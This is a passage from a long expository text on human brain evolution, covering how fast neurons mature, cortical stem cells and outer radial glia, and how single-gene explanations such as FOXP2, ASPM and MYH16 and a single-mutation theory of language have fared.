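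An earlier experiment, reported in *2D and 3D Stem Cell Models of Primate Cortical Development* (2016), had found no such difference. In electrical recordings over 30 to 70 days in culture, macaque neurons matured fastest, while human and chimpanzee neurons matured at similar rates. A 2026 review, *Old enough to be a model?*, nevertheless treats slower human maturation as established, citing work with neurons made from human, chimpanzee and bonobo stem cells. On balance, the evidence favours a real difference between humans and apes, but its size is uncertain.

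Researchers have looked for the clock itself in two lines of work. The first concerns how cells package DNA. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and chemical tags on the histones make nearby genes easier or harder to use. Biologists call these tags epigenetic because they change gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. Ciceri and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, suspected that the tags slow the maturation of human neurons, and that cells acquire them before becoming neurons.

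To test this, they gave human progenitor cells drugs that block tagging enzymes, including EZH2, EHMT1/2 and DOT1L, from day 12 to day 20 of culture. They washed the drugs out on day 20 and only then made the cells turn into neurons. Two weeks later, these neurons had more of two proteins typical of mature neurons than untreated neurons did. Blocking EZH2 also made their activity more mature on day 40. The proportion of neurons on day 20 was unchanged, so the drugs had not simply caused neurons to form early. The treatment had therefore changed the progenitor cells in a way that lasted after the drugs were gone and made the resulting neurons mature faster.

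Later interventions also work. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* (2024) reported that an epigenetic programme in immature neurons also prevents rapid maturation after the neurons have formed. Neither result by itself explains a difference from chimpanzees. The drug experiment compared treated and untreated human cells, so it shows that the barrier slows human neurons but doesn't show whether apes have a lower one.

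The other proposed clock is energy supply. Mitochondria are the structures in a cell that release energy from nutrients. Young neurons have few of them, and those are fragmented and produce little energy (Quanta Magazine, 2023). They grow in number, size and output as the neuron matures. Iwata and colleagues (2023) found that this happens more slowly in human neurons than in mouse neurons, and that human mitochondria were less active. When they stimulated mitochondrial metabolism in human neurons, the cells matured weeks earlier, both in dishes and in living animals. Casimir and colleagues report in a review that reducing mitochondrial activity in mouse neurons slowed their maturation. Metabolism therefore at least partly controls how fast neurons mature.

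But these experiments compared humans with mice. By Song and colleagues' dates, the human and mouse lines separated about 96 million years ago, 16 times as long ago as the human and chimpanzee lines did. Much of the slowing could have happened before there were any apes, and a mechanism that explains a large difference between humans and mice may explain little or none of the smaller difference between humans and chimpanzees.

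### One setting or many?

Some findings do look like a single programme running at different speeds. *Cell type-agnostic transcriptomic signatures enable uniform comparisons of neural maturation* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate the age of human brain cells from their gene activity. When the model was applied to mouse embryos, its estimates correlated strongly with the real age of the neurons (0.94), although mice develop far faster than humans. The order of events has changed little between the two species, and a common mechanism might adjust the speed.

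So far, however, researchers keep finding more mechanisms. *Old enough to be a model?* lists protein stability, the rate of protein production and metabolism among the factors that slow the development of human cells. Miki Ebisuya's group tested metabolism in human and mouse cells, using the segmentation clock, a rhythm of gene activity that helps lay out the embryo's body. The group blocked different metabolic processes and concluded that no single principle sets the tempo, according to Ellipse's *The rhythm of life*. The cells were not neurons, so the conclusion may not apply to the brain. Duplicated genes can also contribute. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys carrying the human-specific duplicated gene SRGAP2C* found 186 genes with a delayed pattern of activity in monkeys carrying that gene.

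A drug that speeds up a whole neuron's development doesn't show that evolution used the same control. Even if it did, a slower clock, like an extra round of stem cell division, could come from one mutation or many. The tissue studies do rule out, fairly convincingly, a single control that slows everything by the same amount. *Developmental gene expression patterns driving species-specific cortical features* (2026) suggests that changes in the timing of shared genes matter because genes unique to a species are relatively rare, but this doesn't establish how many timing changes there were.

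### Does slow maturation improve thinking?

Nobody has shown that slower maturation made human ancestors better at thinking. Miller and colleagues call the evolutionary significance of late myelination uncertain, and suggest that the delay may be a by-product of slow childhood growth. They also note that human decision-making and working memory improve during adolescence, but that no comparable data exist for chimpanzees. If larger brains take longer to mature, as Cerrito and colleagues think, the delay could be a drawback of having a larger brain, with no advantage of its own.

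An experiment in monkeys comes closer to testing whether slower brain development improves cognition. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (2019), Shi, Luo and colleagues added the human version of a brain development gene to macaques. Shi and Su's summary of the work, *A transgenic monkey model for the study of human brain evolution* (2019), reports molecular and cognitive changes that resembled human neoteny. Even if the monkeys' cognition improved, the experiment cannot show that the delay was responsible, because the gene affects brain development in several ways. A better experiment would change the speed of maturation and little else. Iwata and colleagues proposed in 2023 that tools for speeding up or slowing down neuronal maturation could make such an experiment possible.

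The ages in the table also limit what the latest delays can explain. The toddlers who far outperformed chimpanzees at social learning were two and a half years old. Their synaptic genes had not reached peak activity, most of their cortical myelin had not formed, and heavy pruning was years away. Slow development in the first two years may have helped them, since human infants start with less myelin than chimpanzees and perhaps fewer synapses. But later pruning and myelination, which continue to age 30, cannot have produced an advantage that children already have at two and a half.

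## How the cortex makes more neurons: from the radial unit hypothesis of 1988 to outer radial glia

The human cortex makes its neurons before birth, although pruning and myelination continue for decades. The toddlers who outperformed chimpanzees at social learning therefore already had their cortical neurons, roughly twice as many as an ape has. In 1988 the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed the radial unit hypothesis, which describes a simple way evolution could produce such an increase.

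In the hypothesis, early stem cell divisions are symmetric, each producing two stem cells, and build up a pool of founder cells, as *From genes to folds* sets out. Later divisions are asymmetric and produce neurons. The neurons from one founder cell stack up along the fibres of the radial glia in a column, or radial unit. More founder cells therefore give more columns and a larger surface, while more of the later divisions give taller columns and a thicker cortex.

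Cortex size in mammals broadly fits the radial unit hypothesis. The human cortex has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but is only about three times as thick (Stepien, Vaid and Huttner, 2021, *Length of the Neurogenic Period*), so most of the growth was in surface area.

### Counting the doublings

Each round of symmetric division doubles the founder pool, so *n* extra rounds multiply it by 2^*n*. Lewitus, Kelava and colleagues (2014), in *An Adaptive Threshold in Mammalian Neocortical Evolution*, estimated the pool for 17 species. They put it at 0.4 million cells in the mouse and 31 million in humans, a 78-fold difference that requires between six and seven extra doublings. They had no chimpanzee data, but their estimate for the gorilla is 15.9 million, almost exactly one doubling fewer than for humans. They assume that each division takes 45 hours in apes, so one doubling would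 take less than two days.

Soon after the chimpanzee genome came out, the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky gave a popular version of the argument in *The 2% Difference*. He starts with one cell that will give rise to neurons and counts the rounds of doubling. Roughly a dozen rounds are enough for a sea slug, and another 25 or so are enough for a human. Stopping a couple of rounds short of the human number gives a chimpanzee brain, which is a third of the size. The arithmetic is about right, since 2^37 is 137 billion and a threefold difference takes 1.6 doublings. He concludes that relatively few genes control the number of rounds, and that human minds differ from chimpanzee minds because humans have so many more neurons.

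But Sapolsky doesn't count those genes, and even one extra round could come from many mutations. He also treats every round as a doubling, which holds only for the first stage. Suppose a founder cell doubles five times, and each of the 32 resulting cells then divides asymmetrically five times, producing one neuron each time, for a total of 160. One more doubling at the start would raise the total to 320, but one more asymmetric round at the end would raise it only to 192.

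Lewitus and colleagues' figures also show that the size of the founder pool only partly explains the number of neurons. The last row of the table divides their neuron counts by the size of their founder pools.

| | Mouse | Marmoset | Macaque | Gorilla | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder cells | 0.4 million | 0.67 million | 4.4 million | 15.9 million | 31 million |
| Days of neuron production | 9 | 58 | 60 | 103 (estimated) | 112 |
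| Hours per cell division | 18.5 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Neurons in the adult cortex | 13.7 million | 245 million | 1.7 billion | 9.1 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Neurons per founder cell | 34 | 365 | 388 | 572 | 526 |

A human founder cell yields about 15 times as many neurons as a mouse founder cell, and extra doublings at the start can't explain that.

### A second population of stem cells

Part of the explanation came in 2010, when Hansen and colleagues and Fietz and colleagues separately described large numbers of a second kind of radial glia in fetal human cortex. These cells, the outer radial glia, sit in the outer subventricular zone, a thick layer of dividing cells some way out from the inner wall. Anatomists had first seen that layer in macaques.

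Unlike ordinary radial glia, outer radial glia have lost their attachment to the inner surface of the cortex and keep only their fibre to the outer surface, as *The HOPX and BLBP landscape and gliogenic regions in developing human brain* explains. In humans they first appear around weeks 16 to 17 of pregnancy, after about nine weeks of neuron production, according to *BMP7 expression in mammalian cortical radial glial cells increases the length of the neurogenic period*. Wimmer, Brunet Avalos and colleagues found in *Two translocation mechanisms drive neural stem cell dissemination into the human fetal cortex* that the cells then travel outward in two ways. Between divisions, a motor protein pulls the nucleus along the cell, and during division the whole dividing apparatus can also shift. The movement between divisions contributes most to filling the outer zone.

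Outer radial glia can divide into two more outer radial glia, or into one copy and one cell that becomes or produces neurons. The first kind of division matters most for the total number of neurons, because it lets the glia start doubling again after neuron production has begun. In mice, the intermediate cells that divide once more before becoming neurons are mostly used up by that division, but in primates some of them can also renew themselves, according to *Shaping the Brain*.

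Researchers think that outer radial glia produce most of the neurons in the cortex's upper layers, along with some glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Their fibres fan out towards the surface, so the neurons that climb them spread sideways. Stepien and colleagues describe the descendants of one founder cell in a folded cortex as filling a shape closer to a cone than a column. Late divisions can therefore enlarge the surface too, whereas the original hypothesis attributed that growth to early divisions.

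### How long neuron production lasts

Neuron production lasts about 9 days in mice, 60 in macaques and 112 in humans. *Dynamic properties of mitochondria during human corticogenesis* dates the human period to weeks 5 to 20 of pregnancy, and Stepien and colleagues date it to weeks 10 to 25, but both make it about 15 weeks long. Primate cells divide more slowly than mouse cells, so mice and primates differ less in rounds of division than in days. At the division times in the table, a mouse cell has time for about 12 rounds, a macaque cell for 32 and a human cell for 60.

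How many neurons the extra time adds depends on how the stem cells divide. If every division is asymmetric, neurons accumulate at a constant rate, so twice the time gives twice the neurons. If some stem cells are still dividing into two stem cells, the rate keeps rising, and a modest extension adds a great many neurons.

Lewitus and colleagues built a model to find out which kinds of cell division different species need. It combines the number of founder cells, the days of neuron production and the division time with seven patterns of descent from stem cell to neuron. A "mouse programme", in which the cells outside the inner zone never double, predicted the neuron counts of mice and rats to within 2 percent but fell more than 80 percent short for species with highly folded cortices. A "human programme", in which some of those cells double, came within 5 percent for all six highly folded species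 in the model (humans, gorillas, orangutans, baboons, macaques and capuchins). To reach a billion cortical neurons, a mouse would need to produce neurons for 14 times as long under its own programme but only four times as long under the human one.

The same mix of division patterns fits all six species. This is probably the model's most useful result for the comparison with apes, because it means that human stem cells need not divide in any new way. But the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because observations supported the mix only for humans and macaques. For the other four species, Lewitus and colleagues adjusted the mix until the model predicted the correct neuron count.

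They conclude that the length of neuron production may be enough to explain size differences among the highly folded species. Their figures don't support this for humans and gorillas. The human period is only 9 percent longer than the gorilla's, but the human cortex has 79 percent more neurons, and each gorilla founder cell yields slightly more neurons than a human one. By these figures, humans have more neurons entirely because they have more founder cells, much as Rakic's hypothesis predicts.

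The analysis by Lewitus and colleagues may also be weak evidence, because they estimated the gorilla's neuron-producing period from the length of its pregnancy. They measured founder cells only in mice and humans, and inferred the other pools from the size of the brain's fluid-filled cavities or, when that was unavailable, from brain weight. Species with bigger brains may therefore have bigger estimated founder pools partly because of how the pools were estimated. Counts of human cortical neurons also range from 16 to 26 billion depending on the method.

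Rodent experiments support a role for the length of the neurogenic period. Stepien and colleagues report that their experiments linked a longer period to extra neurons specifically in the upper layers, which form last and have grown more than the deep layers in large-brained species.

However, longer neuron production increases upper-layer neurons more towards the back of the cortex than in the frontal regions, which most people associate with human intelligence. This is because the front finishes making neurons earlier, by less than a day in mice but by about three weeks in monkeys. Human frontal regions are very large, but Stepien and colleagues note that researchers have attributed this to more connections, not necessarily more neurons.

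### Ferrets, marmosets and mice

Outer radial glia are abundant in macaques as well as humans, and Fietz and colleagues also found them in ferrets. The cells are therefore not a human novelty, though their large numbers in human tissue had made that seem possible.

Marmosets are the strongest evidence that outer radial glia are not enough to make a large brain. These small South American monkeys have a smooth cortex, but outer radial glia may be about as common in it as in folded ones. Marmosets also produce neurons for 58 days, almost as long as macaques do, and get nearly as many neurons from each founder cell. Lewitus and colleagues estimate that marmosets start with less than a sixth as many founder cells as macaques, which would account for most of the difference in neuron number.

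More recently, idw's *Smooth Instead of Folded* (2026) reports that researchers at the German Primate Center grew marmoset brain organoids, small tissues that imitate early brain development, and found differences in both the shape and the timing of the stem cells. They attribute the marmoset's small, smooth brain to processes at different levels and in several types of stem cell. Since the common ancestor of primates probably had a medium-sized, partly folded brain, marmosets seem to have lost size and folding while keeping the stem cells.

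The ferret's outer radial glia also produce a larger share of astrocytes, a type of glia, than human ones do. So knowing that a species has outer radial glia isn't enough to predict how many neurons they will produce.

Even mice have outer radial glia. The cells are rare in most of the mouse cortex, but Vaid, Camp and colleagues, in *A novel population of Hopx-dependent basal radial glial cells*, found a distinct population near the midline. Lewitus and colleagues could not reproduce the neuron count of the opossum, a marsupial, without including outer radial glia. They inferred that the cells go back at least to the common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals, which lived long before the first primates.

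### A switch that macaques share

If the cells are ancient, we still have to explain why primates have so many. A 2026 study in Science Advances by Pei-Shan Hou, Hung-Chih Kuo, Fumio Matsuzaki and colleagues traced part of the answer to an enhancer near the gene DACH1. The gene itself is very old, since mice have it and fruit flies have a counterpart.

The enhancer is 310 letters long. *A 310-Base-Pair Switch in Primate Brain Evolution* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) reports that in primates it contains a complete binding site for LHX2, a protein that regulates other genes, while the site is incomplete or missing in the other vertebrates the team compared. The team deleted the enhancer from human and rhesus macaque stem cells, then grew cortical organoids from each. Both kinds of organoid had fewer cells carrying HOPX, a protein that marks outer radial glia. *Почему человеческий мозг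 стал таким большим?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that other groups of stem cells hardly changed. Putting the human sequence into the brains of mouse embryos increased the number of cells with features of outer radial glia.

The team also gave mouse embryos extra DACH1 directly and filmed their dividing stem cells for 48 hours. Of 192 daughter cells, 28 became outer radial glia (14.6 percent), compared with 5 of 120 in untreated brains (4.2 percent). This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the cells were independent observations, but they came from only three experiments with extra DACH1 and two without. Giving a cell large amounts of DACH1 may also do more than the enhancer does naturally.

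The Transmitter's *Hasty stem cells highlight limits with cortical organoids* (2026) reports that some radial glia in mouse organoids make neurons earlier than they should. This matters less when researchers compare edited and unedited organoids, since both should share the fault, but it makes the size of an edit's effect in a real fetus hard to judge.

The macaque result matters most for comparing humans with chimpanzees. The deletion lowered the number of outer radial glia in both species, so the enhancer was very probably active in an ancestor that humans share with macaques, long before the human and chimpanzee lines split. The enhancer helps explain how primates differ from mice, but it can't be one of the changes that separate humans from chimpanzees unless the human copy later changed again, which the deletion experiments do not test.

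### What may be new in humans

The human cortex therefore expanded using stem cells, division patterns and at least one enhancer that other primates already had. The clearest human differences are quantitative. Humans have more founder cells, probably produce neurons for somewhat longer, and end up with more neurons.

Some features of the cells may be new in humans. Stepien and colleagues list changes in mitochondrial metabolism and more elaborately branched outer radial glia as human-specific, and both are linked to more stem cell division. Duplicated genes such as ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL may also contribute. But these candidates would mostly make existing kinds of cells divide more, so even a gene that no other ape has could act by changing the number of cells.

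Researchers can test whether one extra early doubling would be enough, because it should enlarge all the layers of the cortex by about the same factor. If humans have proportionally more upper-layer neurons than chimpanzees, something must also have changed later, either in the outer radial glia or in how long they have to produce neurons. Mammals with larger cortices generally have relatively more upper-layer neurons, but that trend comes from comparing species much more distantly related than humans and apes. Direct comparisons of human, chimpanzee and gorilla tissue, such as the one in TU Dresden's *Was uns zum Menschen macht* (2026), are a better test.

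## Single-gene explanations and what became of them, 2001 to the present

A larger cortex might help explain why human children learn so readily, but it doesn't obviously explain speech. In 2001 geneticists found a gene, FOXP2, that seemed to affect speech directly. Within four years, other researchers had proposed single genes to explain the size of the human brain and the shape of the skull. FOXP2's proposed role in speech has held up better than those proposals, but the gene has not turned out to be the explanation of language that many people hoped for.

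### The KE family

The discovery came from a London family, known as the KE family, in which fifteen relatives over three generations had severe trouble learning to speak. Fisher (2025), in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, describes their most prominent difficulty as mastering the sequences of mouth movements that speech requires. They made more mistakes as words grew longer and more complex. They also had trouble using and understanding grammar, although several had a normal nonverbal IQ. About half the children of affected parents had the disorder, the usual pattern when damage to one copy of one gene is enough to cause a condition.

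Geneticists traced the KE family's inherited speech and language disorder to a stretch of chromosome 7. They then found an unrelated boy with similar problems whose chromosomes 5 and 7 had exchanged pieces, breaking a previously undescribed gene, now called FOXP2. In the KE family, all fifteen affected members had the same single-letter change in this gene, and no unaffected relative had it. FOXP2 codes for a protein that attaches to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of other genes. The family's mutation alters the part of the protein that attaches to DNA.

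Later cases confirmed the link between FOXP2 and speech and language disorders. Among 28 people from 17 other families with damaging FOXP2 mutations, 92 percent had a speech disorder and 84 percent had a language impairment. Seven had a severe language disorder but average nonverbal ability.

Two working copies of FOXP2 are necessary for normal speech, but that doesn't make it the "gene for speech", as newspapers called it. A gene can be necessary for an ability without having changed when the ability evolved. Birds, reptiles and fish all have versions of FOXP2, and it is active in the lungs, gut and heart as well as the brain. To connect it with human evolution, researchers needed to find a difference between the human and chimpanzee versions, and evidence that the difference mattered.

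### Two amino acids and an apparent sweep

Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported such a difference in 2002. Apart from some repetitive stretches, the human and mouse versions of the 715-amino-acid FOXP2 protein differ at only three positions. Two of the three changes happened on the human branch after the split from chimpanzees. Asparagine replaced threonine at position 303 (T303N), and serine replaced asparagine at position 325 (N325S). Neither change is the mutation that runs in the KE family.

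Two changes are fewer than the average difference between the human and chimpanzee proteins King and Wilson studied. They stood out because FOXP2 otherwise hardly changes. Only one amino acid had changed in the roughly 130 million years of evolution that separate the mouse from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. At that rate one would expect about 0.05 changes in six million years, and the probability of two or more is about 1 in 1,000. This figure is rough, because a rate based on a single change is very uncertain. About a thousand human proteins are as well conserved as FOXP2, so one of them should show two or more changes by chance. But Enard's team had picked FOXP2 beforehand because of the speech disorder, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. They conceded that the protein might have come under weaker constraint in humans.

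Their more exciting evidence was an apparent selective sweep. They read about 14,000 letters of DNA next to the two changes in 20 people, seven of them African, and used a statistic called Tajima's *D*. It compares two ways of measuring variety. If a population has a constant size, mates at random and experiences no selection, then *S* variable positions among *n* copies of a stretch of DNA should give an average pair of copies

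*S* / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1))

differences. The 20 people had 40 copies with 47 variable positions, which predicts about 11 differences per pair. The actual average was about 4, because most of the variants were very rare. A sweep produces this pattern, since everyone inherits the same recent copy and the only new variety comes from mutations that have had no time to spread. *D* is the actual average minus the predicted one, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. Here it was −2.20, lower than for all but one of 313 other human genes.

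Enard and colleagues concluded that the version of FOXP2 favoured by selection had become fixed in humans within the last 200,000 years, around or after the time anatomically modern humans appeared. They suggested that better speech might have driven the expansion of modern humans. FOXP2 was now linked to a speech disorder, a molecular change and a date that fitted the archaeology.

### Neanderthals and a larger sample

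The first part of the FOXP2 explanation to fail was the claim that the gene's two amino-acid changes had swept through the human population within the last 200,000 years. In 2007 researchers found both changes in FOXP2 sequences recovered from Neanderthals, whose ancestors had separated from ours more than 400,000 years ago, so such a recent sweep was no longer credible. Some geneticists proposed a much older sweep. Others objected that the pattern of genetic variation in living people that had suggested a sweep would not have lasted that long, and suggested that selection had acted on something else nearby. One candidate was a position in a non-coding part of the gene at which most living people differ from Neanderthals.

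Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (*No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, 2018) then showed that the sweep itself had probably never happened. They calculated *D* for the whole gene in 53 people from around the world and compared it with *D* for regions of the same size elsewhere in those people's genomes.

| Sample | *D* at FOXP2 | Average *D* elsewhere | In the lowest 5 percent? |
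|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −1.305 | −0.760 | Yes |
| Africans only | −0.573 | −0.425 | No |
| Non-Africans only | −0.657 | −0.164 | No |

The signal appeared only when Atkinson and colleagues pooled the groups in roughly the proportions of the 2002 sample. The populations that left Africa passed through a severe bottleneck, so their members have fairly similar DNA. Adding a few Africans to a mostly non-African sample brings in many new variable positions, which raises the average difference between pairs predicted from the number of those positions, but hardly changes the actual average. *D* therefore falls even without selection. Enard and colleagues had recognised that population structure could lower *D*, but thought it very unlikely to explain a second statistic that also pointed to a sweep. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated that second test on the whole gene, it was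 not significant either.

In a larger collection of genomes, the three stretches that Enard's team had examined still gave an unusually low *D* among non-Africans. This doesn't support the original claim, because Africans carry the two amino-acid changes too. In one southern African population, the ǂKhomani San, 43 percent of copies have the older letter at the proposed alternative target, which rules out a sweep there through the ancestors of all living people.

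The 2018 analysis by Atkinson and colleagues removed the evidence for a recent sweep, but selection may have acted on the two amino acids earlier. They looked for older selection by comparing human variation in the gene with that of ten chimpanzees, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.68). Bornschein, Zeberg and colleagues (2023), in *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2*, point out that tests for recent sweeps are uninformative about changes that Neanderthals share, because the traces would have vanished long ago.

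### What the two changes do

To test what the changes do in a living brain, a team that included Enard altered the mouse gene in 2009 so that its protein carried both human amino acids. The mice were healthy. Intense stimulation caused more long-term depression, a weakening of synapses, than in ordinary mice in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn movements and habits. In later learning tests, the altered mice switched from deliberate to habitual performance sooner than ordinary mice.

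Bornschein and colleagues put the two changes into separate lines of mice. T303N alone strengthened long-term depression as much as both changes had together, and N325S had no detectable effect. The samples were small (8 and 12), but the results suggest that a single amino acid change, T303N, accounts for the effect.

The connection to speech is less clear. *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders* reports that pups with both changes made as many calls as ordinary pups, with the same length and timing, although other measurements found subtle differences. Comparisons with other species don't settle the question either. N325S also occurs in carnivores and some bats, while whales, which learn some of their calls, have neither change, according to the review *FOXP2*. T303N looked unique to humans until *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* (2026)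 found it in most ray-finned fishes and one lizard. Of the hundreds of vertebrates in that comparison, only humans have both changes. But if T303N accounts for all the effects, as the mouse experiments suggest, it matters less that the combination is unique. The fish are an imperfect comparison, though, because the surrounding part of their protein has also changed.

Comparing people with and without the human changes to FOXP2 would help show what they do, but Bornschein and colleagues found nobody with the older amino acid at either position among 125,642 people. People do differ elsewhere in the gene, but *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* found no link between 13 common variants and language ability in 812 people. This is evidence against FOXP2 as a main source of differences in language ability today, but it can't show what a change that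 everyone carries did for our ancestors. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, describe how such null results led researchers towards explanations involving many regulatory elements.

Many living people have some Neanderthal DNA, but almost none of it lies in a long stretch of chromosome 7 that includes FOXP2. Song and colleagues consider this consistent with an important role for FOXP2 in modern humans. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, says that nobody yet understands what it means biologically. The two amino acids can't explain the absence, since Neanderthals had them too. The stretch also contains other genes. Researchers comparing modern humans with Neanderthals have meanwhile turned to proteins that do differ, such as those of NOVA1 and TKTL1.

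FOXP2 remains important for learning to speak, and at least one of its human changes alters synapses in a circuit that helps animals learn movements. Most other candidate genes have less evidence behind them. The change may have contributed to speech, but nobody has measured how much, and a small improvement in learning movements would be enough to explain the results in mice.

### ASPM and MCPH1: genes for a bigger brain?

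FOXP2 had drawn attention because of a speech disorder. ASPM and MCPH1 (also called *microcephalin*) did so because of primary microcephaly, in which a child is born with a very small brain. Damage to both copies of either gene can cause the condition. Most of the genes involved help stem cells in the developing brain divide. *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)* compares the affected brains in size to those of chimpanzees, gorillas or early human ancestors. It therefore seemed plausible that beneficial changes to the same genes had enlarged the brain during human evolution.

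But many kinds of damage can stop stem cells from dividing properly, and a brain that stays small for that reason need not resemble an ancestor's. The history of ASPM also doesn't closely match the growth of the brain. *Accelerated Evolution of the ASPM Gene Controlling Brain Size* found signs of strong positive selection on parts of the gene, but its evolution sped up several million years before brains expanded in the human line. One part of the protein also changed especially fast in gorillas, whose brains did not triple in size.

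In 2005 one research group published two papers in Science reporting that newer variants of two genes, MCPH1 and ASPM, had recently spread under positive selection. *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes…* gives the estimated ages as 37,000 years for the MCPH1 variant, with a range of 14,000 to 60,000, and 5,800 years for the ASPM variant, with a range of 500 to 14,000. The first estimate roughly coincided with the spread of symbolic behaviour in Europe and the second with the first cities in the Near East, but the ranges are so wide that each variant could have arisen at the same time as many other developments.

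These variants are also normal human variation, as *Tone and genes* stresses, and are unrelated to the mutations that cause microcephaly. Nobody had shown that they affected the brain, and the 2007 tests in *No evidence that polymorphisms* found no association with general mental ability or head circumference. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies*, a 2023 review, adds that brain scans showed no link between the variants and brain volume either. It does mention that other variants near these genes were associated with brain volume or cortical surface area, but in only one sex.

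The evidence for selection weakened too. Population growth and the way people spread across the world could together have produced the same patterns without selection, much as the mixing of populations did for FOXP2. *Tone and genes* reports a weak statistical link between the newer ASPM variant and languages that don't use pitch to distinguish words, but this isn't evidence that the variant enlarges the brain.

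Even if the 2005 claims had held up, they would have told us little about how humans differ from chimpanzees. A variant that arose 5,800 years ago and that many people still lack cannot be part of what separates all humans from other apes. The older amino-acid changes in ASPM could be, so the gene is still a reasonable candidate. But Song and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested those changes experimentally, whereas several groups have tested the human-only gene ARHGAP11B.

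### MYH16 and the smaller jaw

The third idea involved a muscle gene, MYH16. It encodes a protein that gives many mammals a powerful bite, but the human version of the gene no longer works. In 2004 Hansell Stedman and colleagues proposed that this loss had shrunk our ancestors' jaw muscles. Weaker muscles would have put less strain on the skull, which could then have become lighter and made room for a larger brain.

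The hypothesis depended heavily on when the gene stopped working. Once a gene stops working, selection no longer removes mutations that alter its protein, so geneticists can estimate the date from how many have built up. Stedman's team dated the loss to 2.4 million years ago, shortly before brains began to grow markedly in the genus *Homo*, but George Perry and colleagues dated it to 5.3 million years ago. *Relative shortening and functional tethering of spinal cord in adolescent scoliosis*, an expert debate that touches on the gene, reports both dates and calls the hypothesis controversial.

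If Perry's date is right, the supposed barrier to brain growth disappeared millions of years before brains grew larger. The human-line skull from about four and a half million years ago held a brain no bigger than a chimpanzee's. Mice have also lost MYH16, according to *The ancient sarcomeric myosins found in specialized muscles*, as have kangaroos, ruminants and rabbits, according to *Pseudogenes document protracted parallel regression of oral anatomy in myrmecophagous mammals* (2026). These losses suggest that animals can do without the protein once they grind their food more than they bite it. A change of diet could explain the human loss just as well.

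A weaker version could still be true, in which smaller jaw muscles were one of several conditions for a larger skull. But removing an obstacle doesn't make a brain grow, and the change in stem cell divisions would still need its own cause. Each step in the story is plausible, but its supporters never measured how much extra brain, if any, a weaker jaw allows.

### One mutation for language?

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued for a single mutation based on a theory of grammar rather than a particular gene. Chomsky, a linguist, has argued for decades that humans have an innate capacity for grammar. His later work reduces this capacity to one operation, Merge, which combines two units, such as words, into a set that can itself be combined with further units. Repeating Merge can place sentences inside sentences without limit.

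de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, set out the argument as Berwick and Chomsky gave it in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. Merge is all or nothing, so there can't have been a stage at which people had half of it. Only modern humans have it, and all of them do, so it must have appeared and spread in a window of about 100,000 years before they left Africa. That is too short for a long series of mutations, and one must have been enough. Berwick and Chomsky also hold that Merge was first useful for private thought. Without this assumption the first person to have it would have had nobody to talk to, and the mutation would have struggled to spread.

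Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, criticize the first step, which they call the "no half-Merge fallacy". They argue that an operation linguists describe as indivisible may still depend on brain machinery that evolved in several stages. They also doubt that there was a sudden leap in human culture, which the argument for a short window assumes.

de Boer and colleagues instead accepted the assumptions and calculated what follows from them. A mutation has to arise before it can spread, so the probability of success is the product of two numbers. Let *s* be the fitness advantage, so that a carrier with *s* = 1 leaves twice as many offspring as anyone else. In all but very small populations, their formula for the chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone is close to

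1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

Mutations with large advantages do well here, but they are rare. Theory and some experiments suggest that their frequency falls exponentially as the advantage grows. De Boer and colleagues used e^(−30*s*) for this decline, and the table applies both formulas to four sizes of advantage.

| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading to everyone | Frequency, relative to the smallest advantages | Product |
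|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 49% | 1 in 11 trillion | 1 in 22 trillion |

A mutation that doubles fitness is almost 50 times as likely to spread as one that adds 1 percent, but that advantage makes little difference if such mutations almost never occur. The short window matters little, because several mutations can spread at the same time. By these formulas, the average successful mutation adds about 0.066, so a total gain of 1 takes roughly 16 of them. In nearly all of the team's simulations, at least one mutation was larger than average, adding between 0.1 and 0.4.

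The number 30 is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from a small set of experiments on viruses. Those experiments suggested a value between 37 and 53, and the team chose 30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations. Nobody knows the figure for humans, but it would have to be very different to make a single doubling of fitness likely.

A better reply for defenders of the single mutation is that fitness is not the same as ability. The calculation makes it very unlikely that one mutation doubled the number of surviving children, but it doesn't address how likely one mutation is to produce Merge. If Merge had given its first carriers an advantage of only 3 percent, perhaps because they had little culture to use it on, it would have been among the mutations most likely to succeed. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which presents Berwick and Chomsky's side,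 argues more generally that evolutionary history can't explain how a mental mechanism works. That is fair, but it also weakens their own use of a short time window as evidence for a single step. De Boer and colleagues claim only that evolutionary reasoning gives the single-mutation theory no independent support, and they seem to be right.

Geneticists also have not identified the mutation the theory requires. They have found few changes that all modern humans carry and Neanderthals lacked, and de Boer and colleagues note that none of these is specifically tied to language.

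## The search for changed gene regulation, 2006 to 2026

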